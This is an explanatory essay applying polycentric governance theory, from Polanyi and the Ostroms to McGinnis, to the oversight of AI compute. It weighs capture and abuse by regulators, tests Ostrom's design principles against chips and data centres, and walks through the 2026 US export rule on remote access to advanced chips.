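# Polycentric governance and the oversight of AI compute

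## Compute oversight and polycentric governance: the basic ideas

AI compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies and governments use to train and run advanced AI systems. Compute oversight is the rules and checks on who may make, buy, host or use AI compute, and for what. Many bodies have some claim to a role in it, including trade ministries, safety regulators, chip makers, cloud companies and international organisations. A government could put a single agency over all of them. The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several formally independent authorities with overlapping remits adjust to one another under some shared rules. Political scientists developed the idea for American cities and later applied it to fisheries, forests and irrigation.

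### Why regulators look to the chips

Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to build an AI system, and skilled people to combine them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) rates each of these inputs on four properties that make an input easy to govern, and only compute scores high on all four.

Compute is detectable because a large training run takes thousands of chips working together. The building that houses them can cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars, and it needs permits, cooling and an industrial supply of electricity, so satellite images will show most such sites. An owner might still conceal one underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A more serious limit is that satellite images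 don't show what work goes on inside. An observer needs the owner's records for that, and collecting them raises privacy problems because most data centres also serve customers who have nothing to do with AI.

Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by cutting its power or network connection. Users have to own chips or rent them from a cloud company, and while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Published data and algorithms are much harder to restrict because people can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the United States government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

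Inspectors can count chips, but they have no comparable unit for the talent of a research team. Each model of chip has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth, so a rule can set a threshold and an official can check whether a buyer has crossed it.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia designed over 90% of data-centre graphics processors, according to figures from 2021 to 2023. These figures are now dated, and Sastry and colleagues expected that the shares could change. The concentration attracts regulators because a rule that binds a handful of firms reaches nearly every advanced chip in the world. It also means that those firms, and the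 governments that can give them orders, hold a great deal of power over everybody else, which is one reason to ask who should oversee compute.

A finished AI model has few of these properties. Anyone who obtains a copy can run it on a fairly small number of machines, and an outsider will struggle to find out which ones. This is the argument for acting earlier, on the hardware, while a developer is still building the model. The argument has limits, because some narrow systems with dangerous abilities need little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute that any given ability requires. Strict controls also give people a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain. Compute oversight works better on the largest projects than on anything else, and Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing altogether.

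### The kinds of check an authority can hold

An authority, in what follows, is any body, public or private, that can permit, refuse, inspect or report some use of compute. The breadth is deliberate, because a cloud company that can close a customer's account has real power over compute even though no law calls it a regulator. An authority may hold one or more of these checks:

- A licence is permission that a firm must have before it acts. A chip seller, for example, asks a trade ministry for approval before it ships advanced chips to a buyer abroad.
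- Inspection is a right to go and look. An official walks through a data centre and compares the chips in the racks with the entries in a register.
- A reporting duty obliges somebody else to pass on what they know, as when a cloud company notifies a regulator that a customer's training run has passed a set size.
- Allocation means deciding who gets capacity. A science ministry might pay for university researchers to use a national supercomputer.
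- The power to disable lets its holder stop chips from working. A manufacturer might send a remote command that locks a batch of chips after smugglers have diverted it.

Sastry and colleagues sorted such measures by whether they make AI development visible, steer resources or enforce rules, and noted that some were already being piloted while others still needed basic research. How much harm each power could do if misused matters more for deciding how to divide authority. If an official ignores a report, nobody learns anything new, but an official who wrongly uses a power to disable compute stops somebody's work at once, perhaps across a whole country.

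### What makes an arrangement polycentric

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, introduced the word "polycentric" in essays he collected in 1951. He contrasted a directed order, where a superior commands subordinates, with one where many independent actors adjust to each other, as in markets and courts. Writers first applied the word to political systems ten years later, according to *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, 2023).

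*The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) examined the American metropolitan region, which had no government of its own. Federal and state agencies, counties, cities and special districts each governed some of its affairs. Reformers called this "organized chaos" and wanted to gather the functions into larger units under one dominant centre. Ostrom and colleagues noted that this model was called "Gargantua". Their own term, "polycentric", means having many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other.

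McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, quotes the passage in which the three also asked whether formally independent centres work as a system, and left the answer to observation. Centres do so to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or use a central mechanism to resolve conflicts. The same test applies to forty governments in one region and to forty regulators of AI compute around the world, and either group might fail it.

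Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, wrote that the earlier paper had "seriously neglected" the shared rules that Polanyi insisted on, which give independent actors a framework for dealing with one another. In his revised definition, many elements act independently of one another but adjust to each other "within a general system of rules". Traders in a market, for example, need no commander, but they do need someone to enforce contracts and property rights, or mutual adjustment gives way to theft. An equivalent for compute would be a rule on whose chip count stands when two inspectorates disagree, or on whether one country's refusal of a licence means its neighbours must review the same buyer.

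He also restated the conditions under which such a system should perform well. Each unit of government must match the scale of the effects it deals with, units must be able to cooperate where all would gain, and they must have some way to settle conflicts. He did not consider overlap in itself wasteful. The FBI and a town police force both investigate crime, but they offer different services to different communities, so merging them would lose something. One could say the same of an electricity regulator and an export-control office that both take an interest in a large data centre.

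Elinor Ostrom, Vincent Ostrom's wife and collaborator, won the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for research on how communities manage shared resources. In *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, she called a system polycentric if citizens can organise several governing authorities at different scales, each with considerable independence to make and enforce rules within a limited scope and area. Some of these authorities are general governments and others are highly specialised. When a small unit fails, people can turn to a larger one, and when a larger unit fails, they can turn to a smaller one. She expected every system of governance, including polycentric ones, to fall short of the best possible rules because such systems are so hard to tune.

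All three definitions include independence and overlap, and the later two add points that the 1961 wording left open. The number of authorities alone does not determine whether a system is polycentric under any of them. McGinnis uses a separate term, multiplicity, for the number of independent decision units so that it isn't confused with polycentricity. For example, ten licensing offices that never exchange information are less polycentric than three that share their findings and accept a common court of appeal.

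### Hierarchy, fragmentation and federalism

Suppose a company wants to fill a new data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and an export office, a safety regulator and a regional planning authority all have some say in the plan.

In a single hierarchy, one ministry commands all three and can reverse any of them. Vincent Ostrom called this arrangement monocentric, meaning that a single office has the final word on making, enforcing and changing the law. Its attraction is that everyone knows who decides. Ostrom objected that the people at the top have limited knowledge and too much to do, while their subordinates slant their reports to please them, so the centre controls less than it appears to.

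Mere fragmentation looks much like polycentric governance on an organisation chart, because the same three independent bodies appear in both. In the fragmented case, the export office and the planning authority each ask for a chip count but don't compare the answers, and neither they nor the safety regulator ask what the company will train. McGinnis does not count overlapping jurisdictions as fully polycentric if they cannot coordinate to an appreciable degree. One therefore has to watch an arrangement work to find out whether it is polycentric or only fragmented, and the answer may change from one year to the next.

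Whether a federal system is polycentric depends on whether one body can always overrule the rest. Vincent Ostrom held that the American federal design, as Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended it in the 1780s, meets the conditions for polycentricity. In that design, separate branches can veto each other, and two levels of government act on the same citizens without either being simply the other's superior. McGinnis describes a different kind of federalism, writing that a strictly federal system, with every part nested inside a larger one up to a single national authority, would be fragmented but not fully polycentric. In such a system, the planning authority decides about land only until the national government chooses to decide instead.

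A polycentric arrangement for the same data centre would let each authority refuse on its own grounds, require all three to share what they find, and send their disagreements to a tribunal that none of them controls. McGinnis concedes, however, that organising collective action in such a system can be expensive, and that citizens may find it hard to tell which official to blame when a policy goes badly. He also lists coordination failure and structural inequity among the defects that real polycentric systems are prone to.

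There is still some dispute over whether the definition of polycentric governance should include good results. McGinnis's ideal combines a structure of overlapping authorities, a process of mutual adjustment and an orderly, efficient outcome, but he calls systems "proto-polycentric" if they have the structure and process, whether or not they achieve the outcome. A definition based only on structure and process is more useful for judging compute oversight. If a system counted as polycentric only when it worked, the claim that polycentric oversight works would be true by definition and wouldn't help anyone design such a system.

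### Capture and abuse

An overseer of compute can fail the public in two opposite directions.

Capture occurs when an authority serves the interests of those it regulates, or of another narrow group, instead of the public. Bribery is the crude form. More often, probably, a licensing office relies on the chip industry for technical knowledge, its senior staff hope to work in the industry later, and after some years the staff see most applications as the applicants do. The office then approves a sale it should have refused.

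Abuse by an overseer occurs when an authority uses its power over compute for its own ends. A government that can disable chips remotely might switch off a rival country's chips during a trade dispute. Officials who may inspect a company's workloads might pass its secrets to a favoured competitor. Sastry and colleagues listed concentration of power and leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing AI through compute.

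A captured authority allows what it should stop, and an abusive one stops or seizes what it should leave alone. The difference matters because guarding against one failing can increase the risk of the other. A public worried about capture will want a regulator with the money and power to stand up to the richest companies in the world, but such a regulator is also well equipped for abuse. Adding a second authority does not solve this problem. If a chip purchase needs two approvals, a buyer who has captured one office still has to get past the other, but either office can block an honest buyer for bad reasons. If disabling a cluster requires the consent of two authorities, neither can misuse the power alone, but a single captured authority can keep a dangerous cluster running. One office can also have both failings, as when a regulator that has grown close to a leading company waives the rules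 for it and denies approval to its competitors.

Vincent Ostrom was mostly concerned with abuse of power. Thomas Hobbes had argued that whoever makes and enforces the law must stand above it, since a ruler who promises to obey is making a contract with himself. Ostrom accepted that this holds where there is one final authority. He proposed having several authorities instead, each with enough independence and veto power to hold the others to the rules, together with courts in which private persons can challenge officials. He observed that nobody had yet conceived of a government in which a specialised enforcer could uphold those rules alone. On this view, no one can enforce a strict charter against an all-powerful compute agency.

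Elinor Ostrom described a problem closer to capture, in which a local leader or elite takes over some self-governing groups and changes the rules only to its own advantage. The problem is worse where leaving the group is hard. She looked to larger governments, which have a duty to protect all citizens, to correct these "local tyrannies". This remedy depends on the larger government being better run than the smaller one and having authority over it. That authority is far from obvious when the smaller unit is a sovereign state with its own chip industry.

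Both arguments give some reason to divide authority over AI compute, but neither shows that any particular division will do more good than harm. A company facing several overseers may go to the most lenient. Each overseer may assume that another is watching, or so many may hold a veto that they can't decide anything. The question is when dividing oversight among independent authorities protects the public from capture and abuse, and when a single agency would do better.

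## Whether Ostrom's findings carry over to compute

The Ostroms based their case for divided authority mainly on studies of American police departments in the 1970s and of communities that had shared water, fish or pasture for generations. Both settings are very different from data centres. Whether a regulator of AI compute can learn anything from these studies depends on what the researchers measured and how closely compute resembles what they studied.

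### Small and large police departments

Reformers of the period wanted to merge the many small police forces around American cities into a few large ones. According to *Police Patrol in Metropolitan Areas* (Parks 1976), they complained that fragmented policing performed poorly and needed massive restructuring. They assumed that economies of scale would let a large department serve each resident better or for less money. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University tested this assumption by comparing similar neighbourhoods, some with their own small department and others under a big-city force. They did so in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville.

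Ostrom and Whitaker's Chicago study, *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, compared one big-city police department with two neighbourhood-sized ones in five Black neighbourhoods. One reason to study Black neighbourhoods was the racial gap in how residents rated the police. In a 1966 national survey, 9% of Black residents of large central cities in the top income band gave the police the highest rating for protecting their neighbourhood, compared with 55% of white residents in the same band and 72% of white suburbanites.

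The usual remedy at the time was a more professional force, with recruitment on merit, general rules and a clear chain of command. Ostrom and Whitaker doubted that this would help. The Los Angeles police department was famous for its professionalism, yet of the 121 complaints of excessive force it received in 1964, it upheld only 21, and it gave none of the officers the usual penalty for the offence. They suggested that professional standards may have done more to insulate the police from outside criticism than to reduce discrimination. This gives some reason to doubt that expert staff would keep a single compute agency honest.

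Across the series, the Bloomington researchers found no case in which a large centralised police department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods on their range of indicators. They also surveyed 80 metropolitan areas and found that the most efficient departments in areas with many departments got more output from the same inputs than the efficient ones in areas with few.

Radio communication and crime laboratories, however, worked better when a few producers supplied a whole area. Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, in *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), concluded that agencies can divide policing by territory or by function, so a town can run its own patrols and send its evidence to another agency's laboratory. The parallel for compute would be several inspectorates that visit data centres but share one register of chips and one laboratory for examining suspect hardware.

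The parallel is limited. In those 80 areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same citizens. The police studies are therefore good evidence that small authorities can work side by side, but much weaker evidence about two authorities inspecting the same site. Advocates of divided authority rely on that overlap to expose a captured inspector. The researchers measured residents' satisfaction and the cost of services, among other things. Hardly anybody can tell whether an export office has approved a sale it should have refused, whereas residents know whether a patrol car came. The 1977 study also covered small and medium-sized metropolitan areas, where the forces had state and federal governments above them.

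Earlier work on California's water industry had suggested why small units might do well. Small and medium-sized cities were better than large ones at monitoring performance and costs, a community could change its contract with a larger supplier, and dissatisfied residents could move. With compute, the threat of moving is likely to weaken oversight, because the people whom oversight protects mostly stay where they are, while AI developers can rent chips in another country. The kind of competition that disciplined a police chief in Illinois could therefore reward the most lenient compute regulator.

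The later history of policing is less encouraging too. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2016), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, reported that community policing was generally ineffective and in many ways unsustainable once departments had adopted it widely. They blamed poor fit between nested public safety organisations, and perverse incentives from federal policy and police militarisation. *Community policing on American Indian reservations* likewise lists reliance on federal funding among the barriers. This may mean that divided authority failed, or that authority was no longer really divided, since a local force that depends on federal grants will tend to follow federal priorities. On either reading, it matters who funds a compute authority as well as who appoints its head.

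### Commons that lasted

Elinor Ostrom's better-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries, where it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is gone for the rest. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that people will ruin any such resource, because each herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage. He concluded that only private ownership or outside coercion could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom replied with cases he thought impossible, including Spanish and Philippine irrigation systems, Swiss and Japanese mountain villages, and fisheries off Canada and Indonesia. Some of these arrangements had lasted for centuries and others had failed, and she compared the two groups.

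Ostrom's first case, which she studied for her doctoral thesis, was the West Basin, a body of groundwater under the coast of southern California. Private water companies, city utilities, oil companies and others were pumping out too much water, and seawater was seeping in. The area had several overlapping jurisdictions and no single body in charge. The users met monthly in a private water association, faced each other in court, and asked the legislature and then the citizens for a special district to replenish the basin. Ostrom noticed that the same people behaved quite differently in each of these settings.

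People often and rightly cite the case as a triumph of self-government, though the pumpers used a court and a legislature to complete it. They also had a strong motive, since each of them stood to lose a well to saltwater. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, players who shared a resource took less and earned more together when they could talk before deciding, though standard game theory predicted that talk without enforcement would change nothing. Like the pumpers, these players would themselves suffer from any damage they did to the resource.

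### What kind of good computing capacity is

The Ostroms classified goods by two properties, each ranging from low to high. One is subtractability (economists usually call it rivalry), which is how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. The other is how hard it is to keep people from benefiting. The table adds compute to some of their examples.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
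|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private goods: food, cars, time on AI chips | Common-pool resources: fisheries, groundwater |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs | Public goods: national defence, safety from dangerous uses of AI |

Chip time is a private good, like food or cars, because one customer's use leaves less for others and the owner can exclude people. Compute therefore largely lacks the defining problem of a fishery, which is the difficulty of keeping people out. Its problem is that a few owners can exclude almost everyone else.

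The safety that oversight produces, however, is a public good. If inspectors stop somebody from using a cluster to build a weapon, everyone who might have been a victim is safer, including people in countries that paid nothing towards the inspection, and one person's safety doesn't reduce another's. As with other public goods, each government would like another one to pay for it.

The work on policing and climate therefore fits compute oversight better than the work on fisheries does. Policing, like compute oversight, produces a public good, though mostly a local one. Elinor Ostrom's 2010 paper on climate change is the nearest precedent for a global public good. An emitter, like a reckless AI developer, keeps the profit from an activity and spreads the risk over the whole world. Ostrom warned against relying on one governmental unit at the global level, because the problem was too complex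 and the actors too diverse. She wanted people close to the events to make the key decisions.

The climate comparison is also limited. Emissions cuts add up, so a city that acts alone still does some good, and it may get cleaner air too. Compute oversight may depend much more on its least strict member. If nine countries inspect large clusters and the tenth rents to anyone, a determined developer goes to the tenth, and the other nine achieve little more than delay. How much this matters depends on how scarce large clusters are outside the nine.

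Data centres do draw on one real common-pool resource when they pump cooling water from a local aquifer. Their operators are then in the same position as the West Basin companies, so the commons research applies directly.

### Public computing programmes as a commons

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sees a closer fit. He argues that writers on AI governance mostly consider private ownership and regulation from above, and neglect a third arrangement, in which the people who produce and depend on a resource govern it together. His taxonomy has two axes. One divides AI into five layers that a community might hold in common: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. The other consists of Ostrom's eight design principles, each of which he treats as a job that some institution has to do.

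His examples for the compute layer include the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC, the European supercomputing programme. Both pool publicly funded computing capacity for broad access. For the model layer, he cites BigScience, a collaboration that trained openly licensed language models on supercomputer time from public grants. He expects the eighth principle, nesting, to turn local commons of this kind into a larger system. For example, a university cluster could be part of a national programme, which could be part of a European one, each with some control over its own queue.

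Garrido-Merchán defines a common-pool resource as one that is hard to keep people out of, and a supercomputer with user accounts doesn't fit that definition. But he counts a resource as a commons if a group collectively holds the decision rights over it, however easy it is to exclude people. In his scheme, rivalry affects only how hard the commons is to sustain, and he considers frontier compute highly rival.

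This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it requires the programmes to show that they qualify. He writes that the third principle, collective choice, most sharply separates a commons from a firm or a regulator. A public programme may qualify if researchers help to write the rules on who gets time and for how long, but if they only apply and a funding body decides, it is a public service with a waiting list. Many programmes probably fall between the two, with users on advisory committees but not in control of the money.

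Either way, the argument concerns allocation. Members of a well-run computing commons have good reason to stop each other from taking more than their share, but less reason to stop a colleague whose experiment endangers people outside the group. Garrido-Merchán offers a good account of how to share public capacity, and sharing it well could make universities less dependent on a few cloud companies. The account mostly doesn't cover licences, inspections of private clusters or powers to disable chips.

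### The eight design principles

Ostrom drew her design principles from self-governing communities that had lasted. They are patterns in those cases, and following them doesn't guarantee success. Compute is not a common-pool resource, so an oversight system that fails to meet one of the principles may still work. The principles are still a useful checklist because most describe things any group of independent authorities would need.

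1. Clear boundaries, around both the resource and the people entitled to use it. Compute oversight meets half of this. Officials can define an advanced chip and count chips, though smuggling blurs the count. The community is harder to define, since a dangerous system could harm people anywhere. Clear borders can also do harm. Levine, in *some remarks on Elinor Ostrom and police reform*, objects that a majority-white jurisdiction can provide safety for white people and not for others. A national compute authority could treat foreigners in much the same way.

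2. Rules that suit local conditions, with burdens in some proportion to benefits. It is unclear whether oversight meets this. A threshold based on chip performance is the same everywhere and goes out of date as algorithms improve. The costs fall heavily on chip sellers and their customers, while the benefit goes to everybody.

3. Participation in changing the rules by most of those whom they affect. Oversight largely fails here. A buyer abroad has no vote on another country's export rules. The remedy is awkward, too. In a fishery the users are the people with most to lose from overfishing, whereas chip companies with a large say in their own regulation may be well on the way to capturing it.

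4. Monitors who answer to the users, or who are users themselves. The technical half looks achievable, given how visible large data centres are. Accountability is unclear. For compute, the monitors ought to answer to the public, and a cloud company that reports on its own best customers doesn't do so in any obvious way.

5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the offence. Regulators can meet this one for ordinary breaches, such as a late report or a missing chip. A mild first penalty makes little sense for a use that could kill many people, and nobody has an agreed ladder of penalties for a government that breaks the rules.

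6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Inside many countries companies can go to court, though seldom quickly or cheaply. Between countries, compute oversight fails. Two states that disagree about whether a buyer is a front for somebody else have diplomacy and not much more.

7. Freedom to organise, without challenge from outside governments. This one is unclear. In a village commons, the threat comes from a state that might sweep aside the villagers' rules. For compute, the corresponding threat is a powerful country whose rules override those of a weaker one.

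8. Nested layers, when the resource is part of a larger system. Oversight meets this in part. A data centre may answer to a local planning office, a national regulator and perhaps a regional body, but above the regional body the layers run out, and the effects of advanced AI don't.

Compute oversight fits Ostrom's principles best where they concern hardware and worst where they concern relations between governments. The West Basin pumpers could turn to a legislature, but rival states have no equivalent, and adding inspectors within each state would not create one.

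### How polycentric systems go wrong

Defenders of polycentric governance have written some of the best lists of its faults. McGinnis names six traps that real systems tend to fall into, and he later developed the idea with Elizabeth Baldwin and Andreas Thiel into an account of dysfunctional syndromes. Each trap is easy to imagine in compute oversight.

Structural inequity is the first trap on McGinnis's list. Groups that begin with more money and better connections can make more use of every authority open to them, so a large chip company can lobby ten authorities while a citizens' group struggles to follow two. McGinnis also expects a bias towards incremental change. Authorities that adjust to each other in small steps may cope with a yearly revision of chip thresholds but fail to respond when a new training method makes the thresholds irrelevant. High complexity is another trap, and it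 favours groups that can afford lawyers.

Rivalry between the United States and China could create structural fissures, with authorities coordinating well within each camp and hardly at all between them. Coordination failure can also occur between offices with the same aims, when each waits for the other to share a file, and Vincent Ostrom admitted that polycentric systems can end in stalemate. The remaining trap is a lack of normative clarity. One authority may want to prevent catastrophe, another to protect domestic industry and a third to widen access for universities, and no one has ranked these aims. When the system disappoints, each authority can then defend its record by citing the aim it did serve.

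McGinnis answers his own list by arguing that even an imperfect system gives people several ways to improve it, since a group that fails with one authority can try another. He doesn't claim that these improvements will always happen, and in some places they haven't. American health care has had federal, state and private authorities, professional bodies, insurers and courts for decades without achieving the order and efficiency of the polycentric ideal. The country spends more per person than any other and still leaves millions uninsured.

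Water supply offers a clearer comparison, because similar structures produced opposite results. New York City's system has been an international model of collaborative management for decades. Flint, Michigan, had the same arrangement of federal, state and local authorities, but its water system became notorious in the mid-2010s for repeated errors and neglect.

Predicting it would require studies that follow many systems over long periods, and few exist. Baldwin identified gaps in the empirical research and proposed a framework for filling them, which would trace how context, day-to-day operations and outcomes feed back into one another as a system changes. The research is also limited in subject matter. According to Bruns (2017), in *Governing Complexity*, researchers have typically studied governments and community organisations that manage natural resources, infrastructure or public services,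 though in principle the concepts should also apply to private businesses. Some of the most powerful actors in compute oversight are private businesses, so applying the concepts to compute relies heavily on an extension that researchers have seldom studied.

### Unequal authorities and large mistakes

Mutual adjustment seems to require rough equality between the parties. Two neighbouring towns can bargain over a shared water main because each has something the other needs and neither can abolish the other. If one authority controls the chips and the rest can only hope to buy some, they may be obeying that authority rather than adjusting to each other. Critics can fairly ask whether the theory assumes a parity that compute oversight lacks.

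McGinnis expects the units in any system of governance to differ greatly in resources, membership and culture, and he sees no reason to restrict polycentricity to similar units. He concedes the critics' worry that governance can amount to "mere domination" when those in power make rules for others and exempt themselves. A truly polycentric system, he says, would give the people subject to those rules some way out.

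This reply addresses differences in wealth better than it addresses dependence. A small country with the only factory for a vital component can resist pressure from a large one, because the large one cannot easily replace the factory. An authority with a big staff is in a weaker position if a stronger government can take away all its powers. The authorities therefore don't need equal budgets, but each needs at least one power that the others can't remove, such as a right to inspect or to publish its findings, and an income that doesn't depend on the strongest member's goodwill. Among sovereign states, the strongest member may refuse to grant these.

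Polycentric systems also learn by trial and error, which may be riskier with compute. A fishing village can try a rule for a season and change it if the catch falls. Its mistake doesn't harm the next village, which may even learn from it. A mistake in overseeing compute may not stay local, and the first serious one could be too damaging for anyone to benefit from the lesson.

Most errors in compute oversight would be much smaller than that, though, such as losing track of a crate of chips or taking a year too long to issue a licence. Authorities with different methods can compare their records on such errors. They can also stage tests, for instance by hiding a known number of chips and seeing which inspectorate finds them. They can't experiment this way with rare, irreversible decisions, such as letting a plainly dangerous training run continue, and an authority's skill at counting chips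 may be a poor guide to how it would handle one. It seems sensible to let authorities experiment freely with inspection and reporting, and to settle in advance who must agree to anything irreversible.

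## Who holds authority over compute, and who can override whom

In December 2026, dozens of public bodies and companies could refuse some use of AI compute. But most of them depend on someone else's permission, which for advanced chips usually comes from one office in Washington. This section follows a chip from its design to a finished training run to show who can stop the process at each stage and who can overrule them.

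### From design to training

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, licenses exports of sensitive goods under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, but BIS controls their export through its foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to chips made abroad with American technology. A chip stays subject to that law even after it is built into a foreign-made server (National Law Review, 2026).

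| Stage | Main authorities | Legal basis | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | BIS | US export regulations | Where a chip designer and its parent company are based | Shipments of advanced chips for designers without approval |
| Fabrication | BIS; the Dutch and Taiwanese governments; ASML and TSMC | US, Dutch and Taiwanese export law; contracts | Orders for chips and for the machines that make them | Supply of machines and finished chips |
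| Export | BIS; trade ministries in countries the chips pass through | Export Control Reform Act; local laws such as Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 | The declared buyer, destination and quantity | A shipment, or nearly all supply to a blacklisted company |
| Hosting | Data-centre operators and cloud companies; BIS; Nvidia | Contracts; the US rule of November 2026 | Customers' names and, for Nvidia, some chips' locations | A customer's access; future deliveries of chips |
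| Power supply | Utilities; planning offices | Energy and planning law | Electricity that a site uses or reserves | A grid connection or building permit |
| Training | The European Commission; officials in some US states; outside evaluators | EU AI Act; state laws; voluntary agreements | Documents, incident reports and sometimes the model itself | In the EU, the sale of a model; in US states, mostly nothing beyond fines |

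Since its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The easiest way to do so is to make the chip for a designer that BIS has approved or authorised. In April, BIS (2026) gave designers until 31 December to apply for approval. The law firm Holland & Knight points out in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify as authorised. A decision in Washington therefore disrupts these designers' orders at a factory in Taiwan unless they already have approval.

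Authority over electricity is more local. A utility can keep a data centre from opening, but it has no good way to judge what a running one is doing. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, wants data centres to report how much power they use and to pay for all the capacity they reserve, so a site that books 100 megawatts and draws 50 would pay for 100. A mismatch between a site's power use and its declared chip imports could alert officials to a problem. But The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites an argument in Tom's Hardware, a technology site, that nobody can work out the number of chips from power use alone.

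### The American rule on renting chips

From 2022 the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies increasingly rented chips in other countries instead. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. So a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could apparently rent time on one in Johor, Malaysia.

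BIS closed most of this route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on 19 November even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. An exporter and a data-centre operator have to work through it roughly as follows.

1. The exporter asks who will use the chips. The rule concerns customers with headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also covers any customer whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company counts.

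2. The exporter adds up the computing power that such customers can use at the data centre. Above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), it needs a licence, wherever in the world the data centre stands. Capacity at separate sites counts together if the sites share work as a single system.

3. The exporter finds out how the data centre screens its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

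4. The exporter also looks at the customer's customers. Holland & Knight note that the chips may need a licence if a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

5. The operator keeps checking after delivery. If it later begins to give restricted customers access above the threshold, it needs a licence itself, even if it had no part in importing the chips. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions.

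6. BIS decides each application case by case. It exempts computing power that a customer uses only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social media companies do, provided that somebody files a report.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A TPP of 12 million is therefore equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which agrees with the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) cites from TechCrunch.

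A cluster of 750 chips is small by 2026 standards. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that an earlier American rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Running 16-bit calculations at 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would need roughly 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training compute at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks. BIS set its limit well below what a company would need to train a leading model quickly, probably because a company could otherwise rent several moderate-sized clusters.

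The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips, for any use, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for a few approved entities. In the five countries, BIS exempts buyers whose ultimate parent is American if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the parties, products and quantities. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence to receive chips that an American-owned competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. BIS may have good security reasons for the exemption, since it can punish an American parent more easily, but the exemption also gives American firms a commercial advantage.

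BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule at the same time. The Biden administration had published that rule in January 2025 to sort countries into tiers with different access to chips and control exports of some AI models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it was unclear during that period which parts still applied.

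The new rule is open to challenge on several points, the most basic being whether BIS has the legal power to impose all of it. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have expanded its authority to cover cloud computing. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also now claims that an October 2023 rule, which prohibited unlicensed exports "for an entity" based in China, always covered chips in a third country if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the data centre's compute. It invites companies that read the old wording differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call assertions of this kind "significant but contestable", and a court may eventually have to decide.

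There are also signs of disagreement inside the US government. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. (An executive order made "Super Intelligence" the official American term for AI.) WilmerHale take this wording as evidence of a split over whether to issue the rule at all. BIS evidently doesn't always decide the purpose of the licences it signs.

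### What Congress may add

Congress was close to passing three further bills in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

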